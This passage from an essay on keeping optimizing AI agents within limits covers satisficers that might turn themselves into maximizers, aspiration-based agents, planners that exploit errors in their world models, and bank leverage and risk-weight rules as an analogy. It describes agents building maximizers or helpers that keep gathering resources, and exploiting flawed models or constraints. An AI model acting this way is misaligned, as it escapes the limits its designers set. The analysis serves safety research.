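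This is evidence that thresholds are practical, but SITAlign is not a mild optimizer, because it still maximizes helpfulness, restrained by a KL penalty. An error in the helpfulness score can therefore still lead it to choose a worse answer. The harmlessness threshold applies to an average over possible continuations, so a single answer can fall below it. The preliminary test used ordinary answers, and the link between score and harmlessness may be weaker for answers that an optimizer has selected.

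### Whether a satisficer would build a maximizer

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011), the researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers. The argument has four premises:

1. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches its threshold.
2. It can turn itself into a maximizer of the same utility, or build one.
3. A maximizer gets at least as much expected utility as a satisficer, because it takes the best option every time. The exception is when others punish it for being a maximizer.
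4. For an agent that can rewrite its own code, becoming a maximizer may be simpler than working out a detailed plan.

Whenever a satisficer has an acceptable plan, it can also acceptably become a maximizer and let the maximizer carry out the plan, which may be easier. This shows that a satisficer may become a maximizer, but not that it prefers to. If painting two cars meets the threshold, the satisficer is indifferent between painting them itself and handing the job to a maximizer. Satisficing alone doesn't determine which it will do, and several readers of the essay saw this as the real problem.

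One reader gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally's target is an expected prize of nine paperclips. She tosses a coin and gets eight if she loses. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected prize would be 8.5, below her target. As a maximizer she would wait for the ten, which would raise her expected prize to nine.

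Another reader replied that Sally could choose her whole strategy before the toss and plan to refuse the nine, without rewriting herself. Armstrong accepted this but pointed out that she would still be acting like a maximizer. That is true in this game, where only the best strategy reaches the target. When several strategies reach it, she can choose a mild one.

Another reply is to add an upper limit. If the agent needs an expected total between 8 and 11 paperclips, a maximizer would exceed that range, so the agent has a reason not to become one. Armstrong answered that this agent is itself a maximizer with a bounded utility function. His objection is largely a matter of definition, because the upper limit still removes the reason to make as many paperclips as possible.

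The designer could also forbid the agent to build maximizers, but Armstrong considers such a ban very hard to write. Part of the difficulty, according to Arbital, is that at many points in its reasoning an agent can take the top-ranked option as easily as a random good one, so it can start maximizing without a dramatic rewrite. It might also build a helper that keeps gathering resources after the agent has reached its target. The second premise fails for a simple program that can't change itself or build anything complicated, but such a program can do much less.

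### Aiming for a range

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, develops agents that aim for an average result with an upper limit as well as a lower one. The designer gives the agent an aspiration, which is a target value or range for that average. If the aspiration is one pink car and each attempt to make one succeeds 90% of the time, the agent can attempt one car with probability 8/9 and two with probability 1/9. A plan with a higher average misses the target, so the agent has no reason to attempt a third car for extra certainty.

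*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends this to several measures at once. One of its examples is buying ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each. The agent works out which combinations of average results it can still reach, picks actions that keep the target within reach, and adjusts the target after each step. If its model is correct and the target is reachable, the algorithm guarantees an average result within the target range. Planning time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations.

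Restricting the average outcome to a range does not cap any single outcome. An agent could attempt 1,000 cars with probability 1/900 and otherwise do nothing. It would produce one pink car and spend $111 on average, the same as in the careful plan, so a limit on average spending would not distinguish the two plans. The designer can rule out the gamble by limiting the probability of attempting more than three cars, but she has to think of this limit beforehand.

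Many plans usually reach the target, so Dima and colleagues suggest using other criteria to choose among them. The agent can prefer plans whose results vary little, which would count against the gamble. It can also prefer plans close to a default policy learned from people. Another criterion, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future. An agent with ten yes-or-no choices left, each leading to different consequences, could produce 1,024 futures, while one with twenty could produce about a million. The criterion favours situations with fewer possible futures. Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any of these measures completely, because the agent might then exploit their flaws. They suggest making safer actions more likely while keeping some randomness.

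An aspiration-based agent aims for a total, so it needs a model that accurately estimates how much each action produces. A maximizer can choose correctly even if its model only ranks the actions in the right order. If an aspiration-based agent aims for one pink car on average but believes that attempts succeed 45% of the time when the true figure is 90%, it will produce two on average.

*Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (Dumas and Heitzig, 2023) reports the same difficulty in experiments with agents that learned by trial and error. The method gave promising results on simple repeated choices but not in more complex settings, such as a boat race and an empty grid. Early in training, the agents' estimates of future reward were too low, so they chose the highest-scoring actions to make up the apparent shortfall.

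The researchers also tried a simpler rule that subtracts each reward from the remaining target. It was more stable because it depended less on accurate estimates, but it can miss the target by a lot. Suppose the target is 10 and a chance event brings 15 half the time. The agent can't give back the extra 5, so if it gets exactly 10 the rest of the time, it averages 12.5. In a later version with separately trained estimates, the more sophisticated method matched the simple one in the boat race after a million training steps but still did poorly on the grid.

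Dima and colleagues' algorithm avoids these learning problems because it plans with a known model. They ran numerical tests on only one part of it, the search for reference plans that surround the target, and used small random environments. The number of search steps seemed to grow in proportion to the number of measures, although they could not prove this. The tests did not include wrong models.

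### Optimizing only as far as the estimates deserve trust

In 2023 Jeremy Gillen proposed that an agent optimize more strongly when its value estimates are more reliable. The agent learns from examples how good various plans are, and the designer measures its average error on fresh examples of plans that people might follow. The agent then chooses the mixture of plans with the best worst-case value, given that error.

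The calculation is the same as for choosing a quantilizer's q, except that the measured error ε replaces the average hidden cost. For evenly spread scores, the best q is √(2ε), or 0.2 for an error of 0.02, so a smaller error justifies stronger optimization. The resulting agent is often a quantilizer, but it can also avoid the highest-rated plans if their estimates are too noisy. The method caps how much more likely a plan can become and sets the cap based on evidence. On the car task, an agent with q = 0.2 would build a paint factory at most five times as often as people would.

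In *AISC team report* (2023), Gillen and four colleagues examined when an agent needs such a restraint. An agent with well-calibrated beliefs about values does best by maximizing expected value, so soft optimization helps only if the beliefs are miscalibrated. But an agent with miscalibrated beliefs may also be wrong about how reliable it is. Suppose an overconfident agent estimates its average error at 0.0002 when it is really 0.02. It will set q at 0.02, which guarantees a value of −0.01. The correct q of 0.2 would guarantee 0.80, and imitating people would guarantee 0.48.

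Adding more layers of uncertainty doesn't fully solve this. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski asks why a mixture of flawed value estimates should be safe to optimize if each one is unsafe. *AISC team report* similarly argues that an agent that maximizes expected value under approximate beliefs is still optimizing an approximation, and that its beliefs about the error in those beliefs will be approximate too.

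Gillen replies that uncertainty may be easier to learn than values. An agent can follow a simple rule, such as being less certain about situations further from its training data, without knowing what is good in each one. The designer can also measure ε on fresh examples instead of accepting the agent's own figure. This answers much of the objection for tasks like those examples, but such a test may miss rare, severe errors and can't measure errors in situations unlike its examples.

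The team's simulations support the case for avoiding actions with extreme estimates. In one, the size of the error varied randomly from action to action. On average, actions with moderately high estimates had the highest true value, while those with extreme estimates were little better than a random choice. In another, estimates were accurate for safe actions and nearly useless for unsafe ones. An agent that could tell safe actions from unsafe ones avoided the problem, but one that could not was drawn to unsafe actions with high estimates. The simulations show how maximizing goes wrong when beliefs are wrong, but the team left testing soft optimization as a remedy for future work.

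## What a limit must measure to hold when the model fails

An agent that cannot tell which of its estimates to trust needs a limit that works without them. A bettor's 2% cap does this because of three facts about simple bets:

1. She can compare the stake with her balance without using the forecasts she doubts.
2. She can lose at most the stake, so the harm is a known multiple of the quantity she limits.
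3. She has no other way of losing money on the bet, so the harm can't move to something the cap does not count.

If any of these is false, an agent can obey its limit exactly and still do great damage. The limit must also take effect. One football-betting agent wrote a sizing rule but never ran it.

### Constraints checked inside a faulty model

Robots and driving programs often plan with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of actions. The planner tries many sequences of actions in the simulator and carries out the one with the best predicted result. It therefore tends to pick sequences that the simulator overrates. According to *SAFER* (2026), a study of automated driving, the search tends towards the simulator's errors in situations missing from its training data.

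*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that moved a cube with a simulated robot arm. One world model predicted that the cube would attach itself to the arm even when the grip missed, so the planner had no reason to avoid missing. A better search could not fix this, so the researchers collected the planner's failures, retrained the world model on them, then retrained the planner. On the harder tasks, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with this model, and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another.

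*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the problem is very general. Suppose an agent can adjust the probabilities of its actions continuously, and its choices matter both in reality and in the model. Unless the model's ranking of all the agent's possible policies exactly matches their true ranking, it reverses the order of some pair. The two policies may differ only trivially, so the theorem alone is no cause for alarm. The paper therefore also works out how far ahead an agent can plan before a large reversal becomes possible.

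Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ in total variation distance. Then the model can't prefer one policy by more than ε while reality prefers the other by more than ε, as long as the agent plans no more than about

H = ½[1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

steps ahead. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the reward for one perfect step, H is 11 steps. To plan 101 steps ahead with the same assurance, the agent needs a model with a hundredth of the error. A designer can cap the number of steps, and a program can count them without any model. But to choose the cap she needs δ, the model's largest error in any situation, and she can't measure it in situations for which she has no data.

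Hard constraints may look safer, because no predicted gain can outweigh them. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner that samples 1,200 possible plans, filters out those it expects to break a constraint, and samples again near the best of the rest. In one small test, a point had to reach a goal without touching a disk or leaving a square workspace. The researchers made either the constraint signal or the model of motion faulty and ran each version five times. A negative clearance in the table means the point broke the constraint.

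| What the planner used | Closest distance to the goal | Smallest clearance from the disk | Smallest clearance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.21 | −0.85 | +0.64 |
| Exact constraints, correct motion | 0.23 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
| Learned constraints | 0.23 | +0.68 | +0.80 |
| Constraints learned from half the workspace | 3.31 | +0.61 | +0.71 |
| Noisy constraints | 3.94 | +1.00 | +1.25 |
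| Exact constraints, 80% error in speed | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.45 |

When the planner's model had the wrong speed, the planner still had the exact positions of the disk and the boundary, and its planned path avoided both. The actual path broke the constraints in three of the five runs. A hard constraint checked inside a wrong model restricts only the agent's predicted position, so it is not a hard limit on where the agent actually goes.

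Faulty constraint signals made the planner stop short of the goal instead. For the noisy signal, this is probably because the planner scores a plan by its worst step, and the worst of several noisy readings is usually worse than the true worst value. But a faulty signal isn't guaranteed to make the planner more cautious. A signal that left out an obstacle would be as dangerous as the wrong speed, and we can't tell from five runs of a toy problem how common each kind of error is.

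In a harder task, pushing a block past an obstacle, the result depended on what the planner prioritized. One method satisfied all constraints before seeking progress. When Roldan Sanchez and colleagues replaced exact simulation with a learned model, this method still hit the obstacle only 0.4% of the time, but the block ended 105 pixels from the goal instead of 21. They also ran their own method with progress ranked above avoiding the obstacle. The block got within 58 pixels of the goal, but the share of time in violation rose from 0.5% to 10.4%.

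### Measuring the danger separately

A limit can use a simpler measurement than the planner's prediction. In another test, the point had momentum and could slow down by at most 1.2 units of speed per step. It needs a distance of s²/2.4 to stop from speed s, so if the disk is 1.6 units ahead, the highest safe speed is about 1.96. This matched the simulations, in which the point avoided the disk at starting speeds of 0.4 and 1.4 and hit it at 2.0 and above.

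A separate controller could enforce this ceiling with a speedometer, a distance sensor and a figure for braking strength. That figure is a model too, but engineers can test it by braking, and it does not depend on the planner's predictions.

The distance reading must also come from outside the planner's model. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, predicts a clear path and can't stop in time. A speed limit that used the robot's own map would fail at the same moment. They also warn that components trained on shared data can fail together, so a second learned model may protect less than it appears to.

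### Bank capital with and without risk models

Bank regulation is the largest real test of both limits that rely on models and limits that don't. A bank's capital is the money that absorbs its losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators set a minimum for two ratios of capital to assets. The leverage ratio divides capital by total exposures, counting safe and risky assets alike. The risk-weighted ratio first multiplies each asset by a weight for its estimated risk, so a bank needs less capital for assets that are safe according to its model.

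Under the international rules known as Basel III, the basic minimums for high-quality capital are 3% of total exposures and 6% of risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has $3 billion of capital and holds only mortgages.

| Average risk weight | Most it can hold under the risk-weighted rule | Fall in value that would then wipe out its capital | Most it can hold under the leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
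| 100% | $50 billion | 6% | $100 billion |
| 50% | $100 billion | 3% | $100 billion |
| 20% | $250 billion | 1.2% | $100 billion |
| 10% | $500 billion | 0.6% | $100 billion |

The risk-weighted limit loosens as the estimated risk falls, much as a bettor's stake grows with the estimated edge, while the leverage ratio limit stays fixed. *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017) reports that before the financial crisis of 2007–08, when most large banks faced only the risk-weighted rule, the median large European bank had assets of about 33 times its common equity. Some banks reached 50 times, a level at which a 2% fall in asset values wipes out the equity.

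The first Basel agreement, in 1988, had only five risk weights. Later versions let banks calculate weights with their own models. In the Bank of England speech *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) estimated that a large bank's models could contain several million parameters. Banks typically estimated credit risk from 20 to 30 years of data and market risk from less than five, a period that might not include a crisis.

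Banks also gain from low estimates of their risk, because capital is expensive. Choi, Holcomb and Morgan (2018), in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage*, cite evidence that banks using their own models exaggerated how well capitalized they were. This is a form of model exploitation in which the optimizer can also adjust the model.

### Which ratio predicted bank failures

Haldane and Madouros compared the two ratios across about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed or needed government help. Risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly between the banks that failed and those that survived, but leverage ratios averaged 1.2 percentage points lower in the failed banks, a difference significant at the 1% level.

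Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) found the same ordering among 76 large banks. Of the measures they tested, the leverage ratio was the best single predictor of failure and the risk-weighted ratio was the worst. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman and colleagues, 2021) also reports that simple indicators often did better than complex ones for large banks. In its simulations, simple methods were most likely to outperform complex ones when data were scarce and extreme losses were relatively common.

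The ranking reversed among the roughly 8,500 American banks with federal deposit insurance. Most of these banks were small, and 442 failed. The risk-weighted ratio was significant at the 1% level, while the leverage ratio was not significant even at 10%. Haldane and Madouros suggest that small banks' risks may be easier to model, or that the leverage ratio may have lost its predictive value because American regulators already enforced a leverage limit, so banks near it bought riskier assets. Buckmann and colleagues found a similar reversal among large North American banks, which fits the second explanation better, though the risks in that region may also have been different.

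All of this evidence comes from one crisis, and the samples of large banks probably overlap heavily. It supports the view that a measure independent of the banks' models held up better where those models were most complex. It is weaker evidence about what happens once regulators enforce that measure, because the ratio's predictive power outside North America was measured in a period when few banks had reason to manipulate it.

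### When a small quantity can do large harm

A limit can use a quantity that is easy to measure but a poor guide to the possible damage. Suppose a share costs $100, and a trader sells call options for a premium of $1 per share, which let the buyer purchase shares at $110 at any time in the next month. If the price rises to $300, the trader loses $189 per share. No multiple of the premium is certain to cover the loss, because the share price has no ceiling.

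Limiting the trader to $1,000 of premium can encourage more dangerous trades. The trader could collect that amount by selling options on 1,000 shares at $1 each, or on 10,000 shares at 10 cents each with a purchase price of $150. If the share reaches $300, the first position loses $189,000 and the second almost $1.5 million. The second would look safer under a model that rules out a price of $300.

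The trader can again cap the loss at a known multiple of the premium by also buying options to purchase the same shares at $120. If these cost 60 cents each, the net premium is 40 cents and the largest possible loss is $9.60 per share, or 24 times the net premium, provided that the seller of those options pays what is owed. A $1,000 limit on net premium then caps the loss at $24,000, whatever happens to the share price.

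Bank regulators faced the same problem with credit derivatives, in which a bank insures someone else's bonds against default. A bank that insures $100 million of bonds might receive $1 million a year and show only a small amount on its balance sheet. Choi and colleagues explain that the American version of the leverage ratio counts the effective amount insured.

A suitable quantity to limit is hard to find for software agents, because the resources an action uses are a poor guide to the damage it can do. An agent can delete a customer database with one short command that takes almost no computing time, so a limit of $10 a day on computing would not prevent it. A limit of ten emails a day would still allow one false announcement to a mailing list with 50,000 subscribers.

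A better limit restricts what the agent can change. Suppose it can edit at most 100 customer records a day, and restoring a record from a backup costs at most $20. Repairing a day's errors then costs at most $2,000, however confident the agent was. But this figure leaves out the effects of people acting on a wrong record before someone corrects it. If the records control drug doses or bank transfers, limiting the number of edits does not bound the harm.

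The quantilizer also caps harm at a known multiple (1/q) of a baseline, but that baseline is the harm people would do in the agent's place, and the designer may not know how large it is.

### Harm that moves to something unlimited

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who values several attributes of the world and an agent whose objective includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources, so the agent can keep improving its score by taking resources from the omitted attributes, and it eventually drives them to their lowest possible levels. The paper also gives conditions under which the person's losses are unbounded.

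A small example shows how much depends on what the designer limits. A news site divides four units of effort equally among advertising income, reading time, accuracy and variety. The owner's value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four levels, so a level close to zero lowers it sharply. An agent then shifts effort to maximize income and reading time, though no level can fall below 0.01.

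| Limit | Income | Reading time | Accuracy | Variety | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 1.99 | 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −7.8 |
| Accuracy at least 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.01 | −3.8 |
| Income and reading time at most 1.2 each | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

Protecting accuracy alone leaves the agent free to take everything from variety. Capping the two things the agent seeks works much better, because it limits how much effort the agent needs to take from anything else. The designer doesn't have to list the attributes at risk, but she does have to know that each extra unit of income takes only one unit from elsewhere. If raising income by 0.2 could ruin accuracy, the cap would fail.

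Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. The objective could refer to the whole state of the world, for example by discouraging changes to anything it does not otherwise mention, or the person could keep revising the objective as the agent works. Both require the model of the world to include the attributes that matter.

The result is starkest when every attribute competes with every other. If accuracy also attracted readers, the agent would have some reason to preserve it.

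### Banks under a leverage ratio

A leverage ratio counts all assets equally, so a bank at its limit can raise its expected profit by replacing safe assets with risky ones. American regulators introduced such a rule in 1981. Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in 1987 that it had encouraged some banks to hold fewer safe, easily sold assets. The only test from that period found no significant shift towards risk, but the test was weak because the rule seldom constrained banks.

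The newer American rule allowed a better test because it applied only to the largest banks. Choi and colleagues compared 15 of these with the 18 next largest. After regulators settled the details in 2014, the average yield on the covered banks' securities rose by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the others. Higher yields usually mean higher risk. The researchers found no similar shift in loans. Liberty Street Economics' *Leverage Ratio Arbitrage All Over Again* (2020), a summary from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes that the banks acted well before the rule took effect in 2018.

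The covered banks did not become clearly riskier overall, because those closest to the limit also raised their capital ratios. Choi and colleagues call the rule only partly effective, since it reduced leverage without making the banks safer.

European evidence is more favourable. Acosta Smith and colleagues studied banks in the European Union from 2005 to 2014 and estimated that a binding leverage ratio raised risk-weighted assets by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points of total assets. The extra capital more than offset the added risk, and the estimated chance of distress fell with minimum ratios of 3%, 4% and 5%. It still fell when they assumed three times as much extra risk-taking. But their measure of risk-taking relies on risk weights, so it could miss a shift towards assets whose weights are too low.

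They argue that the two requirements work together. The leverage ratio limits the damage when risk weights are too low, but a bank can exploit it by holding riskier assets, and the risk-weighted requirement limits how far the bank can do so. With a minimum leverage ratio of 3% and a minimum risk-weighted ratio of 6%, a bank at its leverage limit with an average risk weight of 30% can raise that average to 50% without adding capital. Beyond 50%, it needs more capital for any further risk.

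Using several measures also lets regulators set each one less strictly. Buckmann and colleagues looked for thresholds that would have flagged 85% of the large banks that failed. The leverage ratio alone needed a threshold of 5%, and the risk-weighted ratio alone needed 9.04%. When they combined the two ratios with a measure of stable funding, the thresholds fell to 4.15% and 5.52%.

### The output floor and current Basel rules

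Basel III keeps both ratios and adds a restraint on banks' models, called the output floor. Under the final version, which regulators agreed in 2017 and many countries are still phasing in, a bank may use its own models for some risks, but its total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard weights would give.

Suppose the standard weight for a bank's mortgages is 35% and its own model gives 10%. For $100 billion of mortgages, the model alone would require $0.6 billion of capital at the 6% minimum. The output floor raises the average weight to 25.4% and the requirement to $1.5 billion. The leverage ratio is stricter here, requiring $3 billion. For riskier assets, the output floor can be the stricter limit, and then further errors in the bank's model can't lower the requirement.

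In March 2026, American regulators proposed going further for the largest banks. Those with at least $700 billion in assets would use a single set of standard methods instead of approaches based on their own models, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) presented the change as a way to make the rules simpler, more consistent and more sensitive to risk. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that on 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said it expected to finalize its Basel rules shortly.

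Standard weights stop a bank from using its own risk estimates, but they do not stop it from shifting risk into assets with low weights. Haldane (2013) recalled in a speech that the few broad weights of the first Basel agreement seemed to encourage this shift. That complaint led regulators to allow banks to use their own models. A standard weight is also an estimate, and a mistake in it affects every bank at once.

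### Many small exposures to the same error

As in the betting tests, a cap on each exposure does not limit the total. Suppose a bettor places 50 even-money bets at the same time, each with 1% of her wealth, and the true chance of winning each is one half. If every pair of bets has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of her overall result, as a share of her wealth, is

c√(n + n(n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of bets and c the stake on each. The table also shows what happens if she spreads the same total over ten times as many bets.

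| Correlation between bets | 50 bets of 1% | 500 bets of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 17.2% | 16.0% |
| 0.2 | 23.2% | 22.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.7% | 35.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

If the bets are independent, a tighter cap on each one reduces her risk even when the total stays the same. If the correlation between bets is only 0.2, a tighter cap makes almost no difference. Even with a million tiny bets, the standard deviation would still be 22.4% of her wealth.

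A faulty model can also make the same error on many bets whose outcomes are independent, such as by overrating every home team. Suppose her true edge on each bet is −5% instead of the +5% she expects. Her 50 bets then lose 2.5% of her wealth on average, and dividing the same total among more bets does not reduce this average loss.

If she estimated the correlations and set a limit on the combined risk, as banks do, the limit would again depend on a model.

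A limit on the sum of all stakes needs no such estimates. If she never has more than 10% of her wealth at stake, she can't lose more than 10% at once, whatever the correlations are. But the limit is very restrictive when the bets really are independent. She must cut each of the 50 bets to 0.2% of her wealth and give up four-fifths of her expected profit, even though the standard deviation of the total at that size is only 1.4%.

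The sum also has to cover every agent that might act on the same mistake. If a firm runs 1,000 copies of a trading agent and lets each risk $1,000, it can lose $1 million from one error while every copy stays within its cap. To prevent this, a program outside the copies has to add up their positions and refuse new orders once the total reaches the firm's limit.
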